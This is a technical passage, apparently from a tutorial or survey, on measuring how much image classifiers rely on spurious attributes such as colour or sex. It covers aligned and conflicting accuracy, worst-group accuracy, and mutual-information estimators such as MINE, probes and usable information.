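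A real network adds up evidence from colour and shape rather than switching between two rules like this, so a clear shape can outweigh a misleading colour. Suppose we show the network each digit twice, once in its usual colour and once in a different one. The accuracy gap is then the share of digits it gets right only in the usual colour, minus the share it gets right only in the different colour. If both shares were 30%, the gap would be zero, even though changing the colour would change whether the answer was correct for 60% of the digits. A large gap on such matched images is therefore good evidence that the network relies on colour, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

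### Correlations that do no harm

Nam and colleagues' colour-naming network, which ignored the digit despite a 99% correlation, has a counterpart in Corrupted CIFAR-10. When they trained a network to name the corruption instead of the object, the correlation cost it little accuracy. These are the unbiased accuracies for both datasets:

| Target | Misleading attribute | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
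|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34 | 99.62 |

They call a bias malignant if it lowers unbiased accuracy relative to the network trained without the correlation, and benign if it doesn't. The comparison in the last column is needed because a low score may just mean that the task is hard, as recognising objects in corrupted photographs is. Without it, a reader might blame the bias for all 77 points that the network lost on that task, when the bias accounts for about 57.

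The training curves fit the explanation that a network learns the easier feature first. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned images quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and fell later. With a benign bias, the two curves were nearly indistinguishable.

The network's architecture can also make a correlation more harmful. Shrestha and colleagues built a dataset in which seven attributes, including the digit's position in a 3 × 3 grid, each matched the digit 70% of the time. For position, the gap was only 2.2 to 8.7 points. They suspected that their convolutional network had trouble locating things in the image, so they added layers that supply the coordinates. The gap rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points, although the correlation in the data was the same.

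Benchmarks with the same percentage of aligned training images can differ in difficulty. At 99.5%, the baseline's unbiased accuracy is 35.34% in Nam and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST and 35.19% in Lee and colleagues' version. On BiasedMNIST at the same percentage, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports 75.1% for a baseline and 92.0% after debiasing. Most of the difference between that 92.0% and LfF's 63.39% was already there before any debiasing.

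### Overcorrection

If conflicting accuracy is higher than aligned accuracy, the gap is negative and r cannot be a share of predictions. The classifier has probably learned to avoid the class that usually goes with the attribute. Such a classifier still relies on the attribute, because changing the attribute would change the prediction.

Small negative gaps may be noise. LfF's −1.0 at 99.5% is well within the sampling error, since a test set of 10,000 digits has only about 1,000 aligned ones. Its −3.8 at 95% is about three standard errors from zero, so slight overcorrection is more likely there. REPAIR's −8.7 is larger, but Nam and colleagues report the best of four variants. If they picked the best variant separately for each column, the calculation would combine results from two networks and make the aligned accuracy look too low.

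On Waterbirds, Seo, Park and colleagues tested SelecMix, a method that blends pairs of training images, and measured 83.71% accuracy on conflicting images and 27.94% on aligned ones. They saved the network at the point in training where its accuracy on conflicting test images peaked. Its conflicting accuracy was the highest of the nine methods they compared, but it misclassified almost three quarters of the aligned images, such as waterbirds on water, where random guessing would misclassify half.

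Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, show that a reversed test can require little skill. They studied VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which the common answers in training are rare in the test set and vice versa. For each type of question, they picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. This got 83.25% of the yes/no questions right without using the images, better than any published method they compared it with. They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its highest-scoring answer, which raised its accuracy on these questions from 43% to 82%. On questions held out from the training data, the same change lowered its accuracy from 79% to 44%.

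Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the same trained model on both kinds of data. For the classifiers here, that means reporting both aligned and conflicting accuracy. Unbiased accuracy can replace aligned accuracy, since readers can calculate the aligned figure from the other two.

### When the worst group tells more

Average accuracy on the aligned and conflicting halves can still hide a group on which the classifier does badly. Shrestha and colleagues found that debiasing methods on CelebA raised accuracy for blond people but lowered it for non-blond people. Each half contains one blond group and one non-blond group, so a classifier that calls more people blond gains accuracy on the first and loses it on the second, and the accuracy gap between the halves may barely change. When they ran LfF with its published setting, it classified 86% of the blond men correctly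 but did poorly on the other three groups.

Worst-group accuracy reveals this kind of failure. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, the method EnD had a slightly higher average accuracy over the four groups than JTT (82.60% against 81.54%), but its worst-group accuracy was much lower (54.56% against 74.68%). JTT is clearly the better choice if the classifier has to work acceptably for everybody.

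Worst-group accuracy is also more useful when there are several misleading attributes. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. A city car on a country road next to a city object is conflicting for the background but aligned for the object, so it doesn't fit clearly into either the bias-aligned or the bias-conflicting set. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem by taking the lowest accuracy across all eight combinations of car type, background and object. EnD's average accuracy on UrbanCars is 80.14%, but its worst-group accuracy is 47.52%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that most debiasing methods have lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars than a plain linear classifier on the same features from CLIP, a pretrained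 image model.

A low minimum doesn't show that the classifier uses the attribute, because a class that is hard to recognise will have a cell with low accuracy either way. The minimum is also biased downwards when there are many small cells, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below its true value. If a classifier were right 63% of the time in each of Colored MNIST's 100 cells, with about 100 test images per cell, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 51%. Worst-group accuracy works best with a handful of cells that each contain plenty of examples. CelebA has few cells, but one of them, blond men, contains only 180 examples.

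## Estimating the mutual information between representation and attribute

Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images is easy to measure because it only requires counting a classifier's correct predictions. Measuring how much information the representation Z contains about the attribute A is harder, because Z is a long list of continuous numbers.

### Why counting works for predictions only

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, calculate the mutual information between a classifier's predictions and a protected attribute directly from frequencies:

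I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(a, ŷ) ln [P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) P(ŷ))].

The sum runs over every combination of attribute and prediction. The ratio compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if attribute and prediction were unrelated.

Take the CelebA baseline that Li and colleagues trained without any conflicting photographs. It got 33.89% of the conflicting test photographs right, and its aligned accuracy works out at 98.3%. They don't give the accuracy for each sex, but if the errors fell evenly on women and men, the predictions for the 720 test photographs would be:

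| | Called blond | Called not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 296 | 64 | 360 |
| Men | 64 | 296 | 360 |

Women called blond make up 296/720 of the photographs, or 0.411. If sex and prediction were unrelated, they would make up 0.25. The two large cells, women called blond and men called not blond, contribute 2 × 0.411 × ln(0.411/0.25) = 0.41 nats. The two small cells contribute 2 × 0.089 × ln(0.089/0.25) = −0.18 nats. I(Ŷ;A) is therefore about 0.23 nats, a third of the maximum of 0.69.

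On a balanced test set like this one, I(Ŷ;A) adds little to the accuracies. The network classifies 82.2% of the women and 17.8% of the men as blond. The difference, 64.4 points, equals the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. This holds for any classifier with two classes and two attribute values when the four cells are equal in size, so I(Ŷ;A) is zero exactly when the gap is zero. The measure is more useful with many classes or several protected attributes at once, and Monnier and colleagues designed theirs for those cases.

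The same calculation doesn't work for Z. The baseline is a ResNet-18, whose last layer reads 512 numbers, and no two photographs are likely to produce the same 512. A table with one row for each value of Z would have 720 rows with one person in each. The row would determine the person's sex, so the formula would return 0.69 nats, even for a network that output random numbers. Coarser rows don't help, because even splitting each of the 512 numbers at its median gives 2⁵¹² possible rows, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

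### MINE: training a critic

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that calculating mutual information exactly is feasible only for discrete variables and for the few problems where the probability distributions are known. Their estimator, MINE, trains a network to distinguish real pairs of the representation Z and the attribute A from mismatched ones, instead of learning the distributions. The network can do this only if Z holds some information about A.

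For a debiased classifier, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that Z stays the same throughout the measurement.
2. Run it on a set of examples and save each example's Z with its true A. Put some of the examples aside.
3. Make a second set of pairs by shuffling the attribute values, so that each Z gets the attribute of a random example.
4. Train another network, the critic, which takes a pair and returns a score, T(z, a). Adjust the critic to make the right-hand side of the formula below as large as possible.
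5. Calculate the right-hand side on the examples put aside, and report the result.

The formula is the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(Z;A) ≥ E_true[T(z, a)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(z, a)],

where E stands for an average over the true or the shuffled pairs. The first term rewards high scores for true pairs. By itself it would be useless, because the critic could give every pair a score of a million. The second term cancels any such gain, since adding a constant to every score raises both terms equally. It also makes high scores for shuffled pairs expensive, because the exponential gives the largest scores most of the weight. A critic that gives every pair the same score gets exactly zero.

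The invented population of 50 women and 50 men shows how this works. There, an on/off Z was on for 40 of the women and 10 of the men, and its mutual information with sex was 0.19 nats. Call a pair matched if it joins "on" with a woman or "off" with a man. Then 80% of the true pairs are matched, against 50% of the shuffled ones. If the critic gives mismatched pairs a score of 0, the bound depends on its score for matched pairs:

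| Score for matched pairs | First term | Second term | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 1.39 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.36 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.33 | −0.13 |

The best score is ln 4, or 1.39, and it recovers the true mutual information. A cautious critic underestimates it, and an overconfident one can even return a negative number. No critic can exceed the true value as long as the averages are exact. In general the best critic is T(z, a) = ln [p(a|z)/p(a)], which says how much more or less likely the attribute value becomes once Z is known. Any other critic falls short by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. (Adding a constant to the best critic makes no difference.)

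The critic learns from small batches, and the gradient of the second term divides by the batch's average of exp T. This average is noisy, which biases the gradient, so Belghazi and colleagues replace it with a moving average over recent batches. They checked MINE on Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information is known. For two single variables, both MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method gave estimates almost indistinguishable from the true value, but MINE was clearly more accurate for two sets of twenty variables.

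Step 5 is stricter than the original definition, which takes the critic's highest value on the sample. A flexible critic can memorise which Z went with which attribute, and this raises the value even if the pairing doesn't hold for new examples. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) therefore describes MINE as a lower bound in the limit of large samples. With a small sample, the estimate can be too high.

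*Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2021) used MINE only to measure trained networks. It passed Z and A through an extra layer each before the critic, and the resulting estimates varied less over 50 random seeds than those from plain MINE. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested MINE against several of the many alternatives now available, including nearest-neighbour and diffusion-based estimators, and found that none was best in every case.

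### The probe bound

If the attribute is discrete, an ordinary probe will do. It has to output a probability for each attribute value, and its score is the cross-entropy on held-out examples, meaning the average of −ln q(a|z), where q(a|z) is the probability it gave to the true value. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the bound

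I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy.

Mutual information is H(A) − H(A|Z), and the probe's cross-entropy is H(A|Z) plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(A) therefore underestimates the mutual information when the probe is bad, and only sampling error can make the estimate too high.

Suppose sex is evenly split, so H(A) is 0.69 nats, and the probe gives four held-out people's true sex probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.92, and their average is 0.32. The representation then holds at least 0.69 − 0.32 = 0.37 nats about sex. (A real test would need far more than four people.)

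The probe-based estimate is closely related to MINE. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows that training a linear probe maximises a bound of the same family. If MINE's critic is T(z, a) = ln [q(a|z)/p(a)], where q(a|z) is the probe's predicted probability, the first Donsker–Varadhan term becomes H(A) minus the probe's cross-entropy, and the second becomes ln 1 = 0 because the probe's probabilities add up to one.

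Conversely, we can turn any critic into a probe by multiplying exp T(z, a) by p(a) and rescaling the results to sum to one for each z. The probe's bound subtracts the average over z of a logarithm, whereas MINE subtracts the logarithm of the average. The average of the logarithm is never larger, so the probe's bound is at least as tight as the original critic's. I therefore see no gain in tightness from MINE for a binary attribute like sex.

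 It is more useful for a continuous attribute such as exact age, where a probe would have to output a whole probability density.

Li and Abd-Almageed object to probes because a network can find a correlation anywhere. In their experiment, a predictor reached 92.3% accuracy on randomly shuffled sex labels, while their MINE-based estimate fell almost to zero. The predictor most likely memorised examples. Judging by the entropy they report, about 61% of their CelebA sample were of the more common sex, so always guessing that sex would be right about 61% of the time, and no probe could reliably do better with random labels for people it had never seen. Memorisation is a good reason to score probes on held-out data, but it does not undermine the probe bound.

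### Why probe accuracy is coarser

Accuracy doesn't measure how close the probe's predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1, so two representations with the same probe accuracy can differ in mutual information. Suppose the attribute is sex, split evenly, and the best possible probe is right 80% of the time on each of two representations. With the first, every person's sex can be predicted with 80% certainty, so H(A|Z) is 0.50 nats and the mutual information is 0.19. The second reveals the sex of 60% of the people and nothing about the other 40%, for whom the probe has to guess. H(A|Z) is then 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28 nats, and the mutual information is 0.42, more than twice as much. These are the lowest and highest values of mutual information possible when the best accuracy is 80%.

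An actual probe may also be badly calibrated, which widens the range. Choi and colleagues prove bounds on the estimate for a probe of given accuracy. If a probe is 80% accurate on an evenly split binary attribute and never gives the true value a probability below 0.01, the estimate can be anywhere between −0.78 and 0.55 nats. They consider large discrepancies unlikely in practice and suspect that accuracy is usually a reasonable substitute.

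*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) warns that probe accuracy is a poor measure of information for rare attributes. If 10% of people have an attribute, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without using Z. The probe's lower bound on mutual information is H(A) minus its cross-entropy. If the probe gives everyone a 10% chance of having the attribute, its cross-entropy equals H(A) and the bound is zero.

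A probe's accuracy still gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe's guesses are discrete, so the table calculation applies to them, and by the data processing inequality Z contains at least as much information about the attribute as the guesses do. For example, the 82.79% accuracy of Ravichander and colleagues' tense probe implies at least 0.23 nats.

### Layer, critic and sample size

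By the data processing inequality, the true mutual information can't increase from one layer to the next, but estimates of it sometimes do. When Choi and colleagues probed a 24-layer speech model for the word being spoken, the linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. Those layers can't contain more information about the word than the earlier ones, but they can hold it in a form that is easier to extract with a linear probe. The estimates were higher at every layer when the team trained the rest of the network as part of the probe.

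For debiasing, the natural representation to measure is the input to the last layer, because it limits how much information about the attribute the prediction can contain. An estimate from an earlier layer measures a different quantity and shouldn't be in the same table column.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using whichever probe predicts best, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They also prove that the representations in BERT, a language model, hold as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, provided that no two sentences have identical representations. The same argument applies to photographs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure what a network has removed. If every photograph has its own Z, then Z holds all the information about sex that the photograph does, whether or not anyone has debiased the network.

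A lower estimate after debiasing can therefore mean that the information is gone, or that it remains in a form the critic can't decode. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes that the relation between a representation and an attribute can be arbitrarily complex without affecting the conditional entropy. In the chest X-ray experiment, a small neural network could still recover the patient's sex after the linear signal was gone. The estimate depends on the critic's architecture and training, so comparing networks requires using the same critic for all of them.

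A critic with more parameters needs more examples. In Belghazi and colleagues' guarantee, the number required grows roughly as d ln d/ε², where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. A critic with 512 input features and one hidden layer of 100 units has more than 50,000 parameters, so the 720 photographs in CelebA's balanced test set are a very small sample to train it on. Li and colleagues measure I(Z;A) on the training set instead, so their estimate describes the training images, not the test images.

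### Units and scaling

Papers that use base-2 logarithms report information in bits. The mutual information with a binary attribute is at most 1 bit, which is 0.69 nats, so a reported value of 0.8 is either in bits or wrong.

The maximum also depends on the data, because I(Z;A) can't exceed H(A). Li and colleagues estimate 0.57 nats for their CelebA baseline and 0.69 for their Adult baseline, both trained without conflicting examples. Both networks encode essentially all the available information about sex. The CelebA estimate is lower because only about a quarter of the people in that training set are women, which makes H(A) 0.57 nats, while the Adult set is evenly split between the sexes, which makes it 0.69.

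Li and Abd-Almageed therefore divide by H(A), which gives the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that Z removes. Their results for FairFace, a collection of face photographs, show how much this can matter:

| Data | Attribute | I(Z;A), nats | H(A), nats | I(Z;A)/H(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Sex | 0.636 | 0.667 | 95.4% |
| FairFace | Sex | 0.480 | 0.693 | 69.3% |
| FairFace | Race (four groups) | 0.762 | 1.386 | 55.0% |

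The FairFace network holds more information about race than about sex when measured in nats, but less when measured as a fraction of each attribute's entropy. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) also divides by the attribute's entropy, to make estimates from different samples comparable. Monnier and colleagues suggest dividing by the entropy of the predictions instead, so readers need to check which denominator a normalised estimate uses.

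### Mutual information as a training penalty

If mutual information can measure bias, a natural next step is to train the network to reduce it. The usual objective is

minimise L_task + λ I(Z;A),

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The difficulty is that Z changes with every training step, so the estimate has to keep up. Monnier and colleagues avoid this by penalising the information in the predictions, which they calculate from frequencies in each batch. Three other methods penalise the representation.

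In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim and colleagues train a bias predictor, which is a probe that learns alongside the classifier. Their objective is

min over the features and classifier, max over the predictor: L_task + λ E[Σ q(a|Z) ln q(a|Z)] − μ L_probe,

where L_probe is the predictor's cross-entropy and μ is a second weight. The λ term is lowest when the predictor is completely unsure of the attribute. The μ term sets up a contest in which the predictor is trained to lower its cross-entropy and the features are trained to raise it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the predictor's gradient before it reaches the feature network. Kim and colleagues wanted the predictor to end up failing because the features no longer contained the attribute, and not because the predictor was badly trained.

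The predictor's failure to recover the protected attribute doesn't by itself show that the features contain no information about it. The predictor's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the mutual information. The features may still encode the attribute in a form this predictor can't decode. Training a new probe on the frozen features is a better test.

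Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, use MINE for the penalty:

min over the features and classifier: L_task + λ max over the critic [E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp T]].

They wanted a representation statistically independent of the attribute, without the delicate balancing that adversarial training requires. If an adversarial predictor becomes too good, they argue, its gradients almost vanish and stop changing the features. They say MINE's critic doesn't have this problem, so they could train it thoroughly before each classifier update, for 80 steps on coloured digits and 40 on faces. Their objective, like Kim and colleagues', is still minimised over one network and maximised over another, so the method is still adversarial but differs in how well the critic keeps up with the classifier.

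Ragonesi and colleagues found MINE more stable with large batches, low-dimensional representations and discrete attribute labels. For faces, they added a 128-unit layer before the classifier's last layer and sorted ages into five-year bins. They also limited the size of the penalty's gradient, which could otherwise outweigh the classification loss. On coloured digits, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the estimated mutual information and raised accuracy on test digits with random colours. In the most strongly biased version they tried, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 86.4%. The gains on faces were smaller, perhaps because age and gender are harder to separate than colour and shape.

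Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, thought that pairing each image only with its own attribute label missed something. A network might make its representation of a red zero independent of the label "red" while leaving it related to the pinks and rubies in other images. Their method, CSAD, extracts one set of features for the target and another for the attribute, then pairs the target features of one image with the attribute features of others that have a similar attribute. A scoring network M is trained to maximise

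−ln(1 + E_similar[exp(−M)]) − ln(1 + E_other[exp M]),

and the feature network is trained to minimise the same quantity along with the classification loss. The aim is that nobody should be able to match an image's target features with the attribute features of any similar image. CSAD reached 94.3% on the same strongly biased digits.

This quantity is useful for training but doesn't estimate I(Z;A) in nats. With the best possible scoring network, it ranges from −1.39, when the two sets of features are unrelated, to 0, when the network can perfectly separate similar pairs from the others. When Li and colleagues later evaluated CSAD, they estimated I(Z;A) separately with MINE.

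## Checking a mutual information estimate

An estimate of I(Z;A) can be too low if the critic is weak, or too high if it has memorised its data. Researchers therefore need to test the estimator before relying on the result.

### Weak and overfitted critics

MINE and probes give lower bounds on the mutual information, and a weak critic gives a loose bound. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested two critics on artificial data with a true mutual information of 1.02 nats and a spiral-shaped distortion that obscured the relationship. A critic with 16 units in each hidden layer gave 0.69 nats, and one with 256 units gave 0.99.

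This kind of error is likely to be larger for a debiased network than for its baseline. The attribute is usually easy to decode from the baseline, so even a weak critic captures most of the information. Debiasing may leave the attribute in a form that only a strong critic can decode, and an estimate made with a weak critic will then overstate how much information the debiasing removed.

A critic can also be too flexible for the amount of data. In another test, Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on 256 pairs of vectors, each 500 numbers long, that shared 4 bits (2.8 nats) of information. The estimate on the training pairs rose past the true value, and the curve showed no change at that point. On held-out pairs, the estimate rose, peaked and then collapsed. An overfitted critic therefore gives too high an estimate on its training data and too low an estimate on new data, and the low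 estimate can make an ordinary network look debiased.

Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point, because the held-out estimate was consistently too low in their tests. The training estimate is reasonable as a best guess, but the held-out estimate is safer for showing that a network still contains information about an attribute.

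### A new critic for the measurement

A debiasing method that uses a critic during training teaches the network to defeat that particular critic. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested how much this matters, using a network that predicted the sentiment of tweets. The critic was trained to predict the tweet author's race from the network's representation, and the network learned to make it fail. Half of the tweets came from each racial group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

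After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary probably did worse because the representation kept changing while it learned. The adversarial training did remove some information about the protected attribute, since a new classifier was right 64.5% of the time on a network trained without an adversary.

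These leaks look small in nats. With two equally common groups, 56.0% accuracy implies mutual information of at least 0.007 nats, and 64.5% implies at least 0.043 nats. A probe can therefore do noticeably better than guessing even when the mutual information estimate rounds to zero.

A new critic with the same design as the training critic may still miss information about the protected attribute. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other families, on Adult and two other datasets. The representations usually leaked less to the family they were trained against than to the others. The measuring critic should therefore differ from the training critic in design as well as in starting weights.

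### How the estimators compare

Foresti and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark from data whose true mutual information is known. For one half, they started with simple distributions and passed each variable through a one-to-one transformation, which makes the data more complicated but leaves the mutual information unchanged. For the other half, they drew pairs of class labels with known mutual information, then replaced each label with a random real image from that class. If the classes are easy to tell apart, the images have exactly the same mutual information as the labels.

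They compared three families. Nearest-neighbour estimators, such as KSG, work from the distances between data points. Variational estimators, such as MINE, train a critic to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. Generative estimators, such as MINDE, train a diffusion model of the data and calculate the information from that. These are some of the errors on images, in nats:

| Estimator | Data | True value 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
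|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | MNIST pixels | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| MINE | CIFAR-10, 16 features | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MINE | CIFAR-10, 512 features | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| KSG | CIFAR-10, 16 features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MINDE-C | MNIST pixels | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MINDE-C | CIFAR-10, 16 features | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

KSG was almost perfect on 16 features but ran out of time on 512 features and on pixels. Another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, had an error equal to the true value at every level, as if it always returned zero. MINDE-C failed numerically on 512 features. But on artificial data with very high mutual information, the generative methods did best, because the variational methods' estimates levelled off far below the true value.

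The row for 512 features is closest to the debiasing case, since a ResNet-18's last layer also takes 512 inputs. The error of 0.05 nats is encouraging, but those features came from a network trained to recognise the classes, which made the class information easy to decode. Debiasing pushes a network to make the protected attribute hard to decode. The MNIST row may be a better guide to what happens when the critic has to do the decoding itself, and MINE's error there was almost half of the true value at 0.5 nats.

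### Which failures matter for a binary attribute

Much of the literature on estimator failure is about large amounts of information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the best possible critic, the variance of MINE's estimate is, for large samples, at least about

(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information and n is the number of shuffled pairs. At 10 nats the numerator is about 22,000. But I(Z;A) can't exceed H(A), which is 0.69 nats for an evenly split binary attribute, and there the numerator is 1. With 720 photographs the bound on the standard deviation is 0.04 nats, and with 10,000 it is 0.01.

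Other upper limits on mutual information estimates are also far above 0.69 nats. InfoNCE, another variational estimator, can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size, but a batch of 128 already allows 4.9 nats. Foresti and colleagues point out that no estimator free of assumptions about the data can exceed the logarithm of the sample size. They also show that when two variables are almost perfectly correlated, a rounding error in the correlation can noticeably change the computed mutual information, but this isn't a concern at 0.69 nats either.

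Their warning about rare events does apply here. Mutual information is an average over examples, and a few examples can contribute most of it. If 1% of people have some attribute A, and A can be predicted perfectly from Z, then I(Z;A) is 0.056 nats, and that 1% contributes more than four fifths of the total. A sample of 720 would include about seven such people, so the estimate would depend heavily on which seven were sampled.

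For a common binary attribute, the main dangers are a critic that is too weak and a sample that is too small. Foresti and colleagues found that the critic's size made little difference, but they tested this on pairs of single numbers, which leave little to decode. The spiral result is a better guide to the risk with representations.

### A protocol for high-dimensional data

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that neural estimators can be reliable under three conditions: the shared information has to lie in a small number of underlying dimensions, the critic has to be expressive enough to capture it, and there has to be enough data to cover those dimensions. Their procedure tests for this as follows:

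1. Train the critic, stopping when the held-out estimate peaks.
2. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on every part.
3. Increase the size of the critic's internal embedding until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report that value with its margin of error.
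5. If the points curve, drop the smallest parts and try again. If only the splits into five parts or fewer are left, report that the estimate is unreliable.

On vectors of 500 numbers with ten underlying dimensions and a true value of 2.8 nats, this method gave 2.8 nats from only 256 pairs. But an estimate can pass the straight-line test and still be wrong. With 16,384 pairs, the result was 2.6 nats, with a margin too narrow to include the true value. The narrow critic's estimate of 0.69 nats for the spiral also passed, with a margin of 0.04, although it missed a third of the information, and the error became visible only with the wider critic.

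The first condition is less restrictive than it sounds for a single binary attribute, because all the information Z contains about a person's sex can be summarized by one number, the probability given Z that the person is a woman. That number can still be hard to learn if the information is spread over many features. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread 2.8 nats over 500 dimensions, about 100,000 pairs were not enough to recover it. In their simplified model, the number of examples needed to detect any information grows roughly as K²/I, where K is the number of underlying dimensions, so halving the information doubles the data required. A partly debiased network therefore needs a larger sample than its baseline. CelebA's balanced test set is too small for the procedure, since splitting 720 photographs into ten parts leaves 72 in each.

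### The network that loses nothing

Even a perfect estimator would face the problem that Pimentel and colleagues' proof about BERT raises for photographs: if the representation loses nothing of its input, debiasing can't have removed any information. The reason is the data processing inequality. The network computes Z from X, so I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A). If someone can also reconstruct X exactly from Z, then I(X;A) ≤ I(Z;A) as well, and the two must be equal:

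I(Z;A) = I(X;A).

This argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so the equality holds even for a network with random weights, as long as it preserves all the information in its input. A photograph of a face usually shows the person's sex, so I(X;A) is close to H(A), and so is I(Z;A) for every such network.

Real networks do discard information, but it is hard to know how much. Reducing a photograph to 512 numbers need not lose any information about sex, since one number is enough to record it. According to *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), complete removal requires the representations to have exactly the same distribution in every group. If photographs determine sex, the network has to map women's and men's photographs to the same points equally often, not just to points that are very close together.

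Mutual information does not depend on how faint a trace of the protected attribute is. Suppose that one feature takes only the values 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and that a network adds 0.001 to it for every man. The feature then reveals each person's sex, so the mutual information I(Z;A) between the features Z and sex A is 0.69 nats if the sexes are equally common. With ordinary weights in the last layer, the shift would almost never change a prediction. Making the shift five times larger or ten times smaller would not change the mutual information, because men's values would still never coincide with women's.

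Mutual information also doesn't depend on how complicated the encoding of the protected attribute is. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Neither feature alone carries information about sex, but together they determine it, so I(Z;A) is again 0.69 nats, even though a linear probe detects nothing.

### Usable information

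Xu and colleagues address this kind of problem by measuring only the information that a limited class of predictors can use. In their example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

To define usable information, choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain size. The family must include predictors that ignore their input. Let H_V(A|Z) be the lowest average of −ln f(A|Z) that any predictor f in the family can reach, and let H_V(A) be the lowest average it can reach without seeing Z. The usable information is

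I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if Z and A are independent. Enlarging the family V never raises H_V(A|Z). If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For the two features with matching or opposite signs, the usable information is 0 for linear probes and 0.69 nats for a small neural network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but little usable information.

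A probe's score, H(A) minus its cross-entropy, is a lower bound on I(Z;A), though possibly a very loose one. It is also a direct estimate of the information that kind of probe can use. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates converge as the sample grows if the family of probes isn't too complex, typically with an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

A drop from 0.60 to 0.05 nats after debiasing can establish that a certain kind of predictor, which used to recover the attribute easily, can now barely do so. The score should therefore come with a description of the probe and the amount of training data. The drop doesn't establish that the network has lost the attribute, and the lossless-network argument gives a reason to doubt that it has.

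The right family of predictors depends on the purpose. Someone worried that an outsider will extract people's sex from stored representations should use the strongest predictors available, while someone who plans to train new classifiers on the representation should use the kind they will train.

Restricting the family also has a drawback, because usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and a classifier's last layer can too. With the two sign features from before, the last layer could add them and call a person blond if the sum is greater than 1. It would then call half of the women blond and none of the men. The predictions would carry 0.22 nats about sex, although the features contained no information about sex that a linear probe could use. Of the two measures, only ordinary mutual information puts an upper limit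 on what the predictions can reveal about sex.

### Lower and upper bounds

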